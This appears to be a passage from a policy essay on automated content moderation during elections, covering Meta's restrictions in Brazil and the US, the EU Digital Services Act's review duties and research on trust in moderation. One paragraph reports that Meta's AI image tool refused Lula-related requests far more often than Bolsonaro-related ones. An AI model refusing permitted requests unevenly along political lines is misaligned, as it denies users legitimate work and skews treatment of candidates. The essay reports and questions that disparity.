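The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, raised the same problem across platforms in an October report. Wallace quotes its finding that platforms increasingly rely on "crowdsourced and automated systems" in place of human oversight, and have disclosed little about how these work or how they are tested. The institute called relying on them as the main form of oversight in a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". Its finding is that evidence is missing, not that automated systems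 make more mistakes than people would. In 2018, when Brazil and the United States also voted within weeks of each other, Facebook set up a "war room" of more than two dozen experts. Meta still has an Election Operations Center, but software now does more of the work.

### Error, unequal error and deliberate bias

Meta's own admissions are strong evidence that it made mistakes. It apologised for the No Kings suspension, blamed automation for Nixon's, and told the Brazilian court that technical errors had caused the problems in Brazil.

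Angelo Longo Ferraro, a lawyer for Lula's campaign, argued at the November hearing that Meta called everything an error without explaining why the errors hit only one side. He said a continuing error "is a pattern", and listed foreign-funded advertisements, negative advertising made with AI and the withdrawal of recommendations for posts that favoured Lula.

His argument depends on how many advertisements each campaign ran. Suppose ten wrongful restrictions all affect the same campaign. If each was equally likely to affect either side, the chance of this is about one in 500. But if one campaign ran four times as many advertisements as the other, and every advertisement carried the same risk, the chance that all ten would affect the larger advertiser is about 11%. To tell these situations apart, the court would need the number of restrictions and the number of advertisements for each campaign.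 It can't get these from one campaign's complaints, since a campaign has little reason to report mistakes that hurt its opponent.

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment came from Meta, which told the court that its Meta AI tool refused 98.1% of requests for images relating to Lula but only 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro. These figures cover image generation, so they don't show that Meta removed more of Lula's posts. They also don't show which rate was the mistake. If the tool was supposed to refuse pictures of candidates, it failed by accepting most of the requests about Bolsonaro. One possible cause of the gap is that the tool recognised the name of a sitting president more reliably than that of a less famous politician, but this is a guess.

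The mistranslated comments show how a technical fault can favour one candidate. "Presidiário" (prisoner) resembles "presidente" (president), so a translation system could confuse them whoever the comment was about. Lula was in prison in 2018 and 2019, before the Supreme Court annulled his convictions, and opponents still bring it up. If the system also turned insults about his imprisonment into remarks about his presidency, the fault helped both men. If it made the mistake only with Bolsonaro's name, the electoral prosecutors' objection would be much stronger. Anyone with access to the system could test this by translating the same comments with each name.

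Deliberate bias has the weakest public evidence. Legum groups the No Kings suspension with other mistakes that hurt Trump's critics. In September, Instagram suspended Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner. Meta also initially rejected advertisements for a critical documentary about Elon Musk. It called both actions mistakes. Legum mentions these cases alongside Meta's $1 million donation to Trump's second inauguration, its $5 million for a White House ballroom and the $25 million it paid to settle a lawsuit by Trump.

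This gives Meta a possible motive, but a list of victims from one side can't show that Meta singled them out. By its own count, Meta wrongly removed about 570,000 items a day in the third quarter of 2025, enough for critics on any side to compile a long list. Legum also asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. Meta did not answer and pointed to Stone's second explanation. The question was reasonable, because in October 2025 Meta had taken down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago at the Justice Department's request. The attorney general announced that request publicly, but nobody has produced evidence of a similar one about No Kings.

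The 50501 Movement takes the repeated suspensions as a sign that they were not mistakes, but an unfixed fault would also cause repeated suspensions. Meta could still be to blame for not fixing it, even without wanting to hurt anyone. If Meta's staff knew that restrictions were hurting one candidate more than the other, as *Folha* reported, it matters a great deal how long they took to correct them. Establishing that would require only a dated record of when staff noticed the problem and when they fixed it, which is easier to obtain than proof of intent.

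### Two hours for two campaigns

Meta's two-hour promise would have shortened some of the restrictions that Lula's campaign complained about. It applies to automatic restrictions on the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns, and there were two such campaigns in the runoff. It would not cover a mistranslated comment, an image request refused by the AI tool or a post shown to fewer people. An account may also stay restricted after a human reviews it within two hours, and a reviewer who sees only the fraud system's warning could uphold a wrongful restriction because of automation bias.

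The promise costs Meta very little. Two campaigns are unlikely to cause more than a handful of restrictions a day, and one trained person on each shift could check them. Extending the promise to everyone would cost much more, but perhaps less than it seems. Meta blocked 206,910 items between 1 and 5 October, or about 41,400 a day. At the worked example's 72 seconds of careful review per item, checking them all would take about 830 hours a day, which is the work of 104 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At five minutes per item, it would take about 430 reviewers. Meta would need more people at the busiest hours to meet a two-hour deadline.

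These figures are rough because the scope of Meta's count is unclear. Meta removes more than five million items a day worldwide, so 41,400 is probably only part of what it removed in Brazil. Some of the blocked items were surely spam or abuse that nobody needed to check. But if the blocks matched the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook as a whole, about 18,600 of them were mistakes. The error rate for political posts could be very different, because the worldwide average mostly reflects spam.

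For an ordinary speaker, being told the reason for a removal would be nearly as valuable as a fast review. A student group can't write a useful appeal if its post is removed for terrorism and it isn't told which words or pictures were the cause. The citizens' rights prosecutors criticised this lack of individual justification in their recommendation. The civil suit also went further than Meta's promise on review, as it sought human review for the students, journalists and social movements in its thousand cases.

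Ordinary users could gain indirectly if Meta investigated each restriction on a campaign and repaired the system that caused it. If the glitches in Brazil were global, as Meta said, a repair would protect everyone they affected. But a reviewer who only lifts the restriction on the campaign leaves the fault in place, just as the Colombian cartoon stayed in the image bank despite 210 successful appeals. The promise might even delay a repair. A presidential campaign complains more loudly than other users and can take Meta to court, so if reviewers quickly fix its problems by hand, Meta has less reason to look for the cause.

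### What a lost hour costs

A restriction does more harm when less of the campaign remains. In late September, half of the Facebook advertisements of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, stopped running for 48 hours. Brown wrote in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands* (2026) that many were still off and that his campaign was not entirely sure why. In-person early voting in Ohio began on 6 October, about ten and a half days after the outage started. Losing half his advertisements for two days therefore took away nearly a tenth of his remaining Facebook advertising time before voting began. The same outage in late April would have taken away about 0.6% of the time then remaining.

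A campaign can make up for some of this by spending the money later, but it can't reach people before they vote if they have already voted. Brown also said that Facebook advertisements brought in most of his online donations, so the outage reduced the money he had to spend. His account comes from a fundraising message, which gave him a reason to stress the damage, and his headline's "potentially thousands of votes" is a guess.

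The length of an outage understates the loss when it happens during an event. Nixon's account was down for perhaps an hour and a half, less than 1% of the 168 hours left before election day, but this happened during a rally where Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was also speaking. Suppose an account gets 10,000 views in an ordinary hour and 100,000 in an hour of a major protest. It loses 150,000 views if it is offline for 90 minutes of the protest. If it is then visible but can't post for two more hours, and gets half its expected views, it loses another 100,000. The total loss is 250,000 views, as many as it gets in 25 ordinary hours. Some viewers will come back in the evening, too late to join the protest.

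It is much less certain whether such losses change votes. Carbonaro cites a survey by Sprout Social, a company that sells social media software, in which 55% of Americans said a post had informed or changed their opinion on whom to vote for. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a post can inform someone without changing their vote. A Pew Research poll found that 58% of American adults consider social media an important way to get news, up from 43% in 2022, and that 76% of those aged 18 to 29 do. This explains why campaigns worry about an hour offline, but it doesn't measure how that hour affects votes. Lula won by 3.6 percentage points despite the restrictions, and his result can't show how many votes he would have received without them.

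Large accounts also recover part of their loss through publicity. Within a day of the No Kings suspension, national news outlets covered it and Meta apologised, so some people probably heard about the protest because of the mistake. A student account with a few hundred followers gets no coverage or apology, and may stay offline for days. If 18,600 legitimate posts disappeared in Brazil around the first round, and each would have had 200 viewers, their authors lost about 3.7 million views, roughly fifteen times the loss in the protest example.

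## Europe's legal duty of human review

Many of the users whom Meta blocked in Brazil got no individual explanation, and the students in Rio Grande do Sul needed a federal court to get their accounts back. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to give every user they restrict a reason and a way to appeal. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, and it places the heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

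### Where the law requires a person

Under Article 17, a platform that deletes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any part software played, and how to challenge the decision. The platform must also send a copy without personal data to the European Commission's public database.

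Article 17 does not require a person to look at a post before the platform removes it. The platform in the worked example could delete all its leftover flagged posts unseen and still comply by sending 167,400 statements a day. Another article, which also doesn't mention human review, obliges platforms to apply their rules diligently and with regard to free expression. A platform might break that article by deleting posts it knows are mostly legitimate.

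The duty of human review begins when a user complains. Under Article 20, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The article covers single posts as well as accounts, so in the EU it goes further than Meta's promise that people will keep deciding appeals over disabled accounts. It does not help users who never complain, and in YouTube's figures for spring 2020, owners did not appeal 97% of removals.

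Users can also take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but need not follow its decision.

The largest platforms must report twice a year on how accurate their automated systems are and how many moderators they have, with figures for each official EU language. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms have enough moderators who speak the local language and know the national context. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that prefers other measures must be ready to show that those measures are equally effective. Meta publishes post-election reports in response to the guidelines and includes them on its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page.

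### Error rates that measure different things

Since July 2025, platforms have had to report in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audits the first reports in that format, which cover the second half of 2025. Most of the reported error rates look very low, but the platforms cannot have calculated them in the same way.

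A little algebra shows this. Let P be a system's precision, R its recall, and q the share of rule-breaking items among those the platform tested. The system's errors are the violations it missed plus the legitimate items it flagged, so

1 − accuracy = q · [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

All eight platforms gave overall values for accuracy, P and R, and the equation then gives q:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items in the test |
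|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No value fits |

Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on something like ordinary posts, few of which break a rule. TikTok's are consistent with a test on posts that nearly all broke one, perhaps because its systems had already selected them. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same set of decisions, because a system with that precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries.

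Precision depends heavily on the choice of test. X reports a precision of 99.8%, but its figures imply that its software wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the legitimate items in the test. At that rate, only about a third of its flags would be correct on the worked example's posts, of which 0.3% break a rule.

At YouTube's recall, its software missed about 665 rule-breaking items for each one it caught, yet software flagged 98% of the videos YouTube removed in the third quarter of 2025. The two figures probably count different things, although they could also both be true if YouTube leaves almost all rule-breaking content up. Meta's EU precision for Instagram, 97%, is also ten points above its worldwide figure for that quarter, which covers all removals, not only automated ones.

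TikTok says its 97.6% figure is the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. What the figure means depends on who confirmed them. If TikTok counted as correct every removal that nobody successfully appealed, the figure would include mistakes that users never appealed or stopped contesting.

The figures by language are even less complete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, so the national average can hide a high error rate in a minority language, such as Hungarian in Slovakia. Pinterest gave no figures by language or country.

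### Who made the decision, and in which language

The public database should match the platforms' own reports, because both describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules:

| Platform, July–December 2025 | Actions in its own report | Actions in the database | Role of software, according to the database |
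|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 91% of decisions fully automated |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | None fully automated |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | None fully automated |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million | 99% partly automated |
| X | 20.9 million | None | Nearly all fully manual |

YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on user content but entered only 170,000 in the database. X's entries concern illegal content and list almost every decision as made by a person on the day the post appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible.

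Meta's entries in the database matter most for the duty of human review. Meta's own reports describe extensive automated moderation, yet the database lists none of its decisions as fully automated, which implies that a person took part in every one. Meta may have read "partially automated" loosely rather than tried to mislead, but its entries are useless for checking whether a person reviewed a decision.

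TikTok is more open about its use of software. In the first half of 2026 it took down about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The number of Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today.

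Moderators are also unevenly spread across languages. In the autumn of 2024, TikTok had 634 moderators for French and 597 for German but none for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024). Another 1,508 worked on material such as photos and profiles without any assigned language. Such numbers are hard to compare between platforms, because YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a language and did not explain what they do, and a moderator who speaks several languages may be counted under each. The zeros are easier to interpret. If nobody at TikTok reads Maltese, a person can review an appeal over a Maltese political joke without being able to make an informed decision.

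### The 2024 European election in 1.58 billion records

The database should at least show whether platforms worked differently during an election. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, collected all 1.58 billion decisions that eight platforms reported for March to October 2024. The period ran from about 14 weeks before the European Parliament election of 6–9 June to 20 weeks after it. For each platform they plotted the number of decisions per day and the average time between a post's publication and the decision. When a day had an unusual spike, they compared its entries with those for the days around it.

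They found no clear change in volume or speed around the vote. They also tested whether platforms had put off election cases, which would have produced a wave of decisions in the autumn about posts from June and July. Only LinkedIn had such a wave. On 11 September it acted against a surge of comments, posted about 45 days earlier, that it labelled as harmful to elections or civic debate.

This could mean that platforms changed nothing for the election, or that the database is too coarse to show what they changed. TikTok reported about 2.6 million decisions a day. If it had removed 10,000 more election posts every day, the total would have risen by 0.4%, far less than its normal variation. The labels add little, since platforms on average gave "scope of platform service" as the reason for about 41% of their entries, and that heading covers anything from nudity to age limits. Four platforms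 never filled in any of the optional fields, and TikTok reported 12,010 decisions dated earlier than the posts they concerned.

More detail in these fields would not reveal wrongful removals, because the database does not include the posts themselves. A deleted joke and a deleted threat can have identical entries. The database also has no entries for posts that the software flagged and a reviewer cleared, or for posts still waiting in the backlog.

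*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis by comparing the database with the risk reports that platforms must file. Several platforms had described special election measures, such as extra monitoring and dedicated teams. Most showed stronger upward trends in the weeks after the vote than before it, with Facebook's the clearest, but the changes were modest. The trend analysis left out the four voting days, when a surge might have been largest, but the daily plots included them and showed no obvious jump. LinkedIn, the one platform with a visible election response, had told regulators that its users do not come for political content.

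Tessa and colleagues also looked for dates when several platforms changed their behavior at once, and matched them to events such as new sanctions on Belarus and the CrowdStrike computer outage. These matches are weak evidence that the events caused the changes, because something newsworthy happens on almost any date.

The database also updates too slowly for anyone to follow a campaign as it happens. In late 2025, X took a median of 30.9 days to submit a decision, and TikTok took 17.6. Many decisions from the last month of a campaign would become public only after the vote.

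### Who goes to an outside dispute body

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions directly to platforms over about two years, and platforms reversed 30%. As with YouTube's appeals, this is the error rate only among decisions that users appealed. The reversals show that internal appeals are more than a formality, but the total does not separate those made by a person from those made by a second program.

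Far fewer disputes go to a body outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), which is free for users and covers Meta's platforms, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, received about 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could accept 12,400. People wanted their accounts back in 44% of the accepted cases, someone else's post removed in 39%, and their own posts back in 16%. The Centre checks whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account.

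| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| User's own post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These rates exclude most cases. In 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, the platform did not hand over the content, and the Centre found for the user by default. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended accounts. Counting defaults as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%, but a default doesn't show whether the suspension was right. A default also doesn't by itself restore the account, because the platform can ignore it.

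Civil society organisations bring many of the complaints about posts left up. Three groups that monitor hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of the cases in which the Centre saw the content, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. The Polish group complained about hate speech spread by prominent politicians. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, mostly over Slovak posts that the software had missed or that nobody had assessed. That rate is good evidence that platforms left up many posts that broke their own rules, but it does not show how often platforms misjudge Slovak posts, because specialists choose cases they expect to win.

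The Centre found errors in both directions under the rules that most affect political speech. It overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech, and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. Under the rule on dangerous organisations, which had been applied to the Ethiopian party's press release, it overturned 22 of 36 removals.

Cases took 65 days on average, too long for most disputes that arise during a campaign. In the three groups' cases, the Centre knew of only a handful of its decisions that platforms had carried out.

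### Mekić v. X

An Amsterdam case shows how these duties apply to one person. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for images of child sexual abuse. X's software, which looks for such material, restricted his whole account. His account stopped appearing in search suggestions, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who did not follow him no longer saw them in their timelines. X did not tell him about the restriction, a practice known as shadow banning, and he learned of it from other users.

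Mekić complained and received an automatic reply that did not mention any restriction. X lifted the restriction within days but took three months to explain it. In January 2024, a letter from X's lawyers identified the post and said that X had looked into it and found no violation. X also said that it had safeguards to protect journalists and researchers from this software, but they had not protected Mekić.

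He sued without a lawyer under a small claims procedure. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken its contract with him, and that the terms allowing it to suspend paid services at will were unfair. It also found that X's messages did not meet Article 17, because they lacked the information he needed to challenge the decision. X had to pay him $1.87 for the lost days of his subscription and €162.43 in costs. It also had to give him an effective point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

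Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first damages award under the Act. But the court awarded the $1.87 under the contract, because Mekić was a paying subscriber. It refused to formally declare that X had violated Article 17, because by then Mekić knew the reasons for the restriction and had not claimed any harm from the breach. A user with a free account could therefore prove a violation of Article 17 and receive no money.

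In a parallel case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the court ordered X to explain how its software had reached the decision. Pinsent Masons reports that X had to disclose the factors involved, any "reputation scores" and the entries in Guano, its internal log of actions against accounts, or face a penalty of €4,000 a day. The explanation is much more useful to a speaker than $1.87, because a list of factors could show whether the software had confused an argument about child abuse images with the images themselves. A court in Ghent also ruled against Meta that year for failing to disclose automated decision-making, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

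### When a person's part is only formal

X's software restricted Mekić on its own. Cases are harder when a person approves what the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar situation in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

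The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would otherwise have no way to get an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made.

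A moderator who approves nearly every flag is in much the same position as the bank. If the moderator's decision depends strongly on the flag, the software is effectively making the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities similarly require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

A high approval rate alone cannot prove that review is only a formality, since a careful team can have the same rate as one that approves flags at random. A court would also need to know how often reviewers approve false flags, which few platforms are likely to have tested. Reviewers' instructions and working conditions matter too. A reviewer who has 23 seconds to decide, cannot see the thread and must write a justification only when overruling the software has little real power to change the outcome.

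The SCHUFA ruling concerns the GDPR, so it does not settle what "solely" means in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. The effect of deleting one comment may be too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but the article should cover suspending a candidate's account in the last week of a campaign. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas a platform usually controls both the software and the review. This makes the platform easier to hold responsible, because it cannot claim not to know how the flag arose.

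Article 20 sets no minimum time or information for the people involved in appeals, so one manager could "supervise" thousands of automated decisions just by signing off on them. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that in October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals system broke the Act, partly because users could not add explanations or evidence. Reviewers who see only the post and the flag are more likely to repeat the software's mistake, however much time they have. Someone who posted satire could often correct that mistake with a one-sentence explanation.

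### The objection on cost and speed

Platforms object that they handle too much content to treat each case individually. X told the Amsterdam court that the number of messages on its service made it impossible to send everyone a notice like the one Mekić wanted. The court replied that X had offered no evidence for this and that the Act requires more of large platforms. The objection carries more weight against human review, which takes staff time, than against notices, which software can mostly write.

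By TikTok's figures, its automated systems took down about 541,000 uploads a day in the EU in the first half of 2026. Checking them all at the worked example's 72 seconds each would take roughly 1,350 reviewers working every day, more than a third of TikTok's current EU staff. At five minutes each, it would take about 5,600. If 97.6% of the removals were correct, as in TikTok's previous report, reviewers would find one mistake in about every 42 removals, or one for every 50 minutes of work at 72 seconds each.

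Reviewers can find mistakes with much less work by checking appeals. If platforms reverse 30% of them, a reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each finds a mistake about every four minutes. At that speed, reviewing all 165 million appeals in the Commission's figures would have taken about 565 people working every day for two years, across every platform in the EU. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 2,350, fewer than TikTok alone has moderating in the EU. The cost of reviewers is therefore a reasonable argument against requiring people to check every removal, but a weak one against careful human review of every appeal.

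Speed is a better argument against making platforms wait for a person before removing anything. If TikTok left the 541,000 uploads visible until someone checked them, most of them would break its rules, and some would do harm within minutes. The platform could remove them at once and have people check afterwards, which would protect viewers, but speakers would still lose the hours before the review. The Act permits this but leaves the choice to the platform. It also requires platforms to handle internal appeals in a timely manner but sets no fixed deadline. A platform could therefore receive a complaint on the Thursday before a Sunday vote, review it carefully, and lawfully answer on Monday, after the vote.

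The Act gives regulators one way to check whether appeals are reviewed carefully. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and an auditor could add wrongly flagged posts to the appeals queue to see whether reviewers catch the errors. The Act does not require that test, and the accuracy figures in the platforms' reports measure the software, not the people who are supposed to correct it.

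## What wrongful removals do to public trust

The Digital Services Act entitles users who complain to a human decision, but they may not accept the result. Platforms depend on legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that a decision-maker has the right to decide and does so fairly. In the decision rule, the cost of a wrongful removal, c_FP, includes any trust the platform loses as a result.

Wrongful removals could lower people's trust in the platform, their willingness to post and their belief that an election was fair. Researchers have to measure these separately because one can change without the others. For example, someone may distrust Meta but still post every day and trust the vote count.

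### Who people trust to decide

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on this question in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. In the summer of 2023, they asked 3,000 Americans to rate bodies that might decide whether to label a post "harmfully misleading". Each person rated 20 of these bodies from 1 to 7 on trust, fairness and authority. Participants had to imagine that they disagreed with the decision, because people seldom question decisions in their favour.

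| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 30 citizens, nationally representative, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored only 0.19 points higher than the coin. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did and rated the best citizen juries above experts, but supporters of both parties gave the algorithm similarly low ratings. Participants judged short descriptions without seeing any actual decisions, and they were not asked to rate a platform's ordinary paid reviewers.

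In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users posts that an earlier group had disagreed about, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. On a perceived legitimacy scale with a 20-point range, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. The difference between contractors and algorithms was small enough to be due to chance.

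Whether people agreed with the decision mattered much more than whether an expert or an algorithm made it. The difference between the strongest agreement and the strongest disagreement was about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. The sample was small, and Pan and colleagues chose divisive posts, where agreement matters more than it would for spam. But divisive posts are also the ones that cause disputes in a campaign.

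A platform can lose trust over a removal that was correct. If it deletes a candidate's false claim about the voting deadline, supporters who believe the claim will think the removal was wrongful. More accurate software would prevent only the loss of trust that comes from real mistakes.

### Removals by software and by people

People also judge software differently depending on what they are asked. In Pan's experiment, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four options, but 34% chose it as the least trustworthy. Some of those who trusted it most did so only if somebody checked its decisions or users could appeal to a person.

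In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a named employee or a program called ModerHate. Whether it was a person or a program made no significant difference to how fair or legitimate people found the removal, or how much they trusted the moderator. The type of post mattered more. Americans rated removing hate speech 1.24 points fairer than removing profanity on a seven-point scale.

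Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, had participants spend two days on a simulated social network, where they saw moderated comments that were either clearly harsh or ambiguous. Participants trusted a moderation decision less, and saw less accountability in it, when the network attributed it to AI instead of other users, especially if the comment was ambiguous.

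The two results are compatible. In the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, the post always broke the rule, so the program was always right, while earlier research suggests that people penalise software more heavily than humans for mistakes. Satire removed by mistake, such as the doctored image of Harris and Walz, is closer to the ambiguous comments in Ozanne's experiment. Neither experiment used a clear mistake, and participants in both saw what happened to someone else's words, not their own.

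In the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, giving the specific reason when software removed a post raised ratings of transparency by 0.41 points but did not make the removal seem fairer. Platforms commonly send a link to their general guidelines. When software had removed the post, such a link lowered ratings of fairness by 0.28 points and of trust by 0.26 compared with giving no explanation.

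None of these researchers tested how an apology affects trust or measured whether trust recovers when a platform restores a post. Meta's apology to No Kings can't show the effect of an apology alone, because the company changed its explanation the next day.

### Whether people go on posting

The best data on willingness to speak come from Reddit, where volunteers run the discussion groups and often explain removals in public. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed users after 11.8 million such explanations from 2021 to 2025. They treated a drop in a user's posting as likely self-censorship if it was sharper than 95% of ordinary month-to-month changes, and expressed this as a probability.

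Users were less likely to censor themselves when a bot explained the removal than when a person did. Compared with a bot's explanation, the average probability of self-censorship was 0.072 higher when a moderator used a personal account and 0.085 higher when the message came from an account shared by the group's whole moderation team. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels like a rule being applied while a person's feels like a judgment, and that an anonymous team makes an appeal seem hopeless.

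Another possible reason is that bots handle different cases. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned accounts that were too new, were unverified or had too few Reddit points, compared with 18% of the teams' explanations. The gap remained when Zhou and colleagues compared removals for the same type of violation, and it was larger for harmful content than for formatting mistakes. But these types are broad, and removals were not randomly assigned to bots or people. Some decline would happen anyway, because people are more likely to have a post removed in a month when they post a lot.

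The data don't distinguish wrongful removals from correct ones, and they include few political posts. Of about 240,000 removed posts sorted by the reason for removal, 194 had broken a ban on political content. Someone whose post was removed for lacking a label can add the label and repost, but a voter who doesn't know why a post about a candidate was removed can't correct it that way.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing different cases. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two, with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. This is good evidence against a large chilling effect from that kind of filter, though hiding offensive posts is milder than deleting legitimate ones.

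People may also fall silent without losing a post. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, built a mathematical model in which a platform removes only toxic posts, whichever side they come from, and the remaining posts reach more readers. Suppose 70% of users support party A, 30% support party B, and everyone approves of posts from their own side and attacks posts from the other. A polite post by a B supporter that reaches 100 people gets 30 friendly reactions and 70 hostile ones. If the removals raise its audience to 120, it gets 36 friendly and 84 hostile ones, so the gap grows from 40 to 48. For an A supporter's post, the gap grows by the same amount in favor of friendly reactions. If users care about these reactions, B supporters post less and A supporters post more.

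The model is not based on data, and the effect requires both a lopsided audience and strong dislike between the sides. But it shows that a minority could go quiet even if the platform made no mistakes and had no political bias.

### How a neutral rule can hit one side harder

People often accuse platforms of bias when they remove more from one political side than the other. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend Trump supporters as Biden supporters. But Trump supporters also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites. A rule against spreading false news would therefore affect them more even if Twitter applied it equally.

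Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar gap using Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. Community Notes lets X users attach corrections to posts when people with different viewpoints agree that the posts are misleading. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

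Neither result proves that platforms are unbiased. Suppose supporters of two candidates, A and B, each publish a million posts, and the platform removes about 18,000 from A's side and 6,000 from B's. Three very different situations could produce these totals. The table gives A's figure first:

| | A's side breaks the rules more | Software wrongly flags A's side more | Software misses B's violations |
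|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 20,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 20,000 / 20,000 |
| Posts removed | 17,960 / 5,990 | 17,960 / 5,990 | 17,960 / 5,960 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,960 / 1,990 | 13,960 / 1,990 | 1,960 / 1,960 |
| Precision | 89% / 67% | 22% / 67% | 89% / 67% |
| Violations left up | 4,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 4,000 / 16,000 |

In the first scenario, A's side breaks the rules more often and the software treats both sides alike, catching 80% of violations and wrongly removing 0.2% of legitimate posts. In the second, the software wrongly flags A's side more often, removing 1.4% of its legitimate posts. In the third, it overlooks more of B's violations, catching only 20% of them compared with 80% of A's.

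Checking a sample of removed posts would expose the excess of wrongful removals, because only 22% of the posts removed from A's side would have broken a rule. That share would be the same whether the two sides behaved differently or the software was lenient towards B. To tell these explanations apart, reviewers would have to check posts that stayed up. Of 1,000 such posts from B's side, about one would break a rule if the software were even-handed, and about 16 if it were lenient. At 72 seconds per post, the check would take 20 hours. The reviewers should not know which side each post came from.

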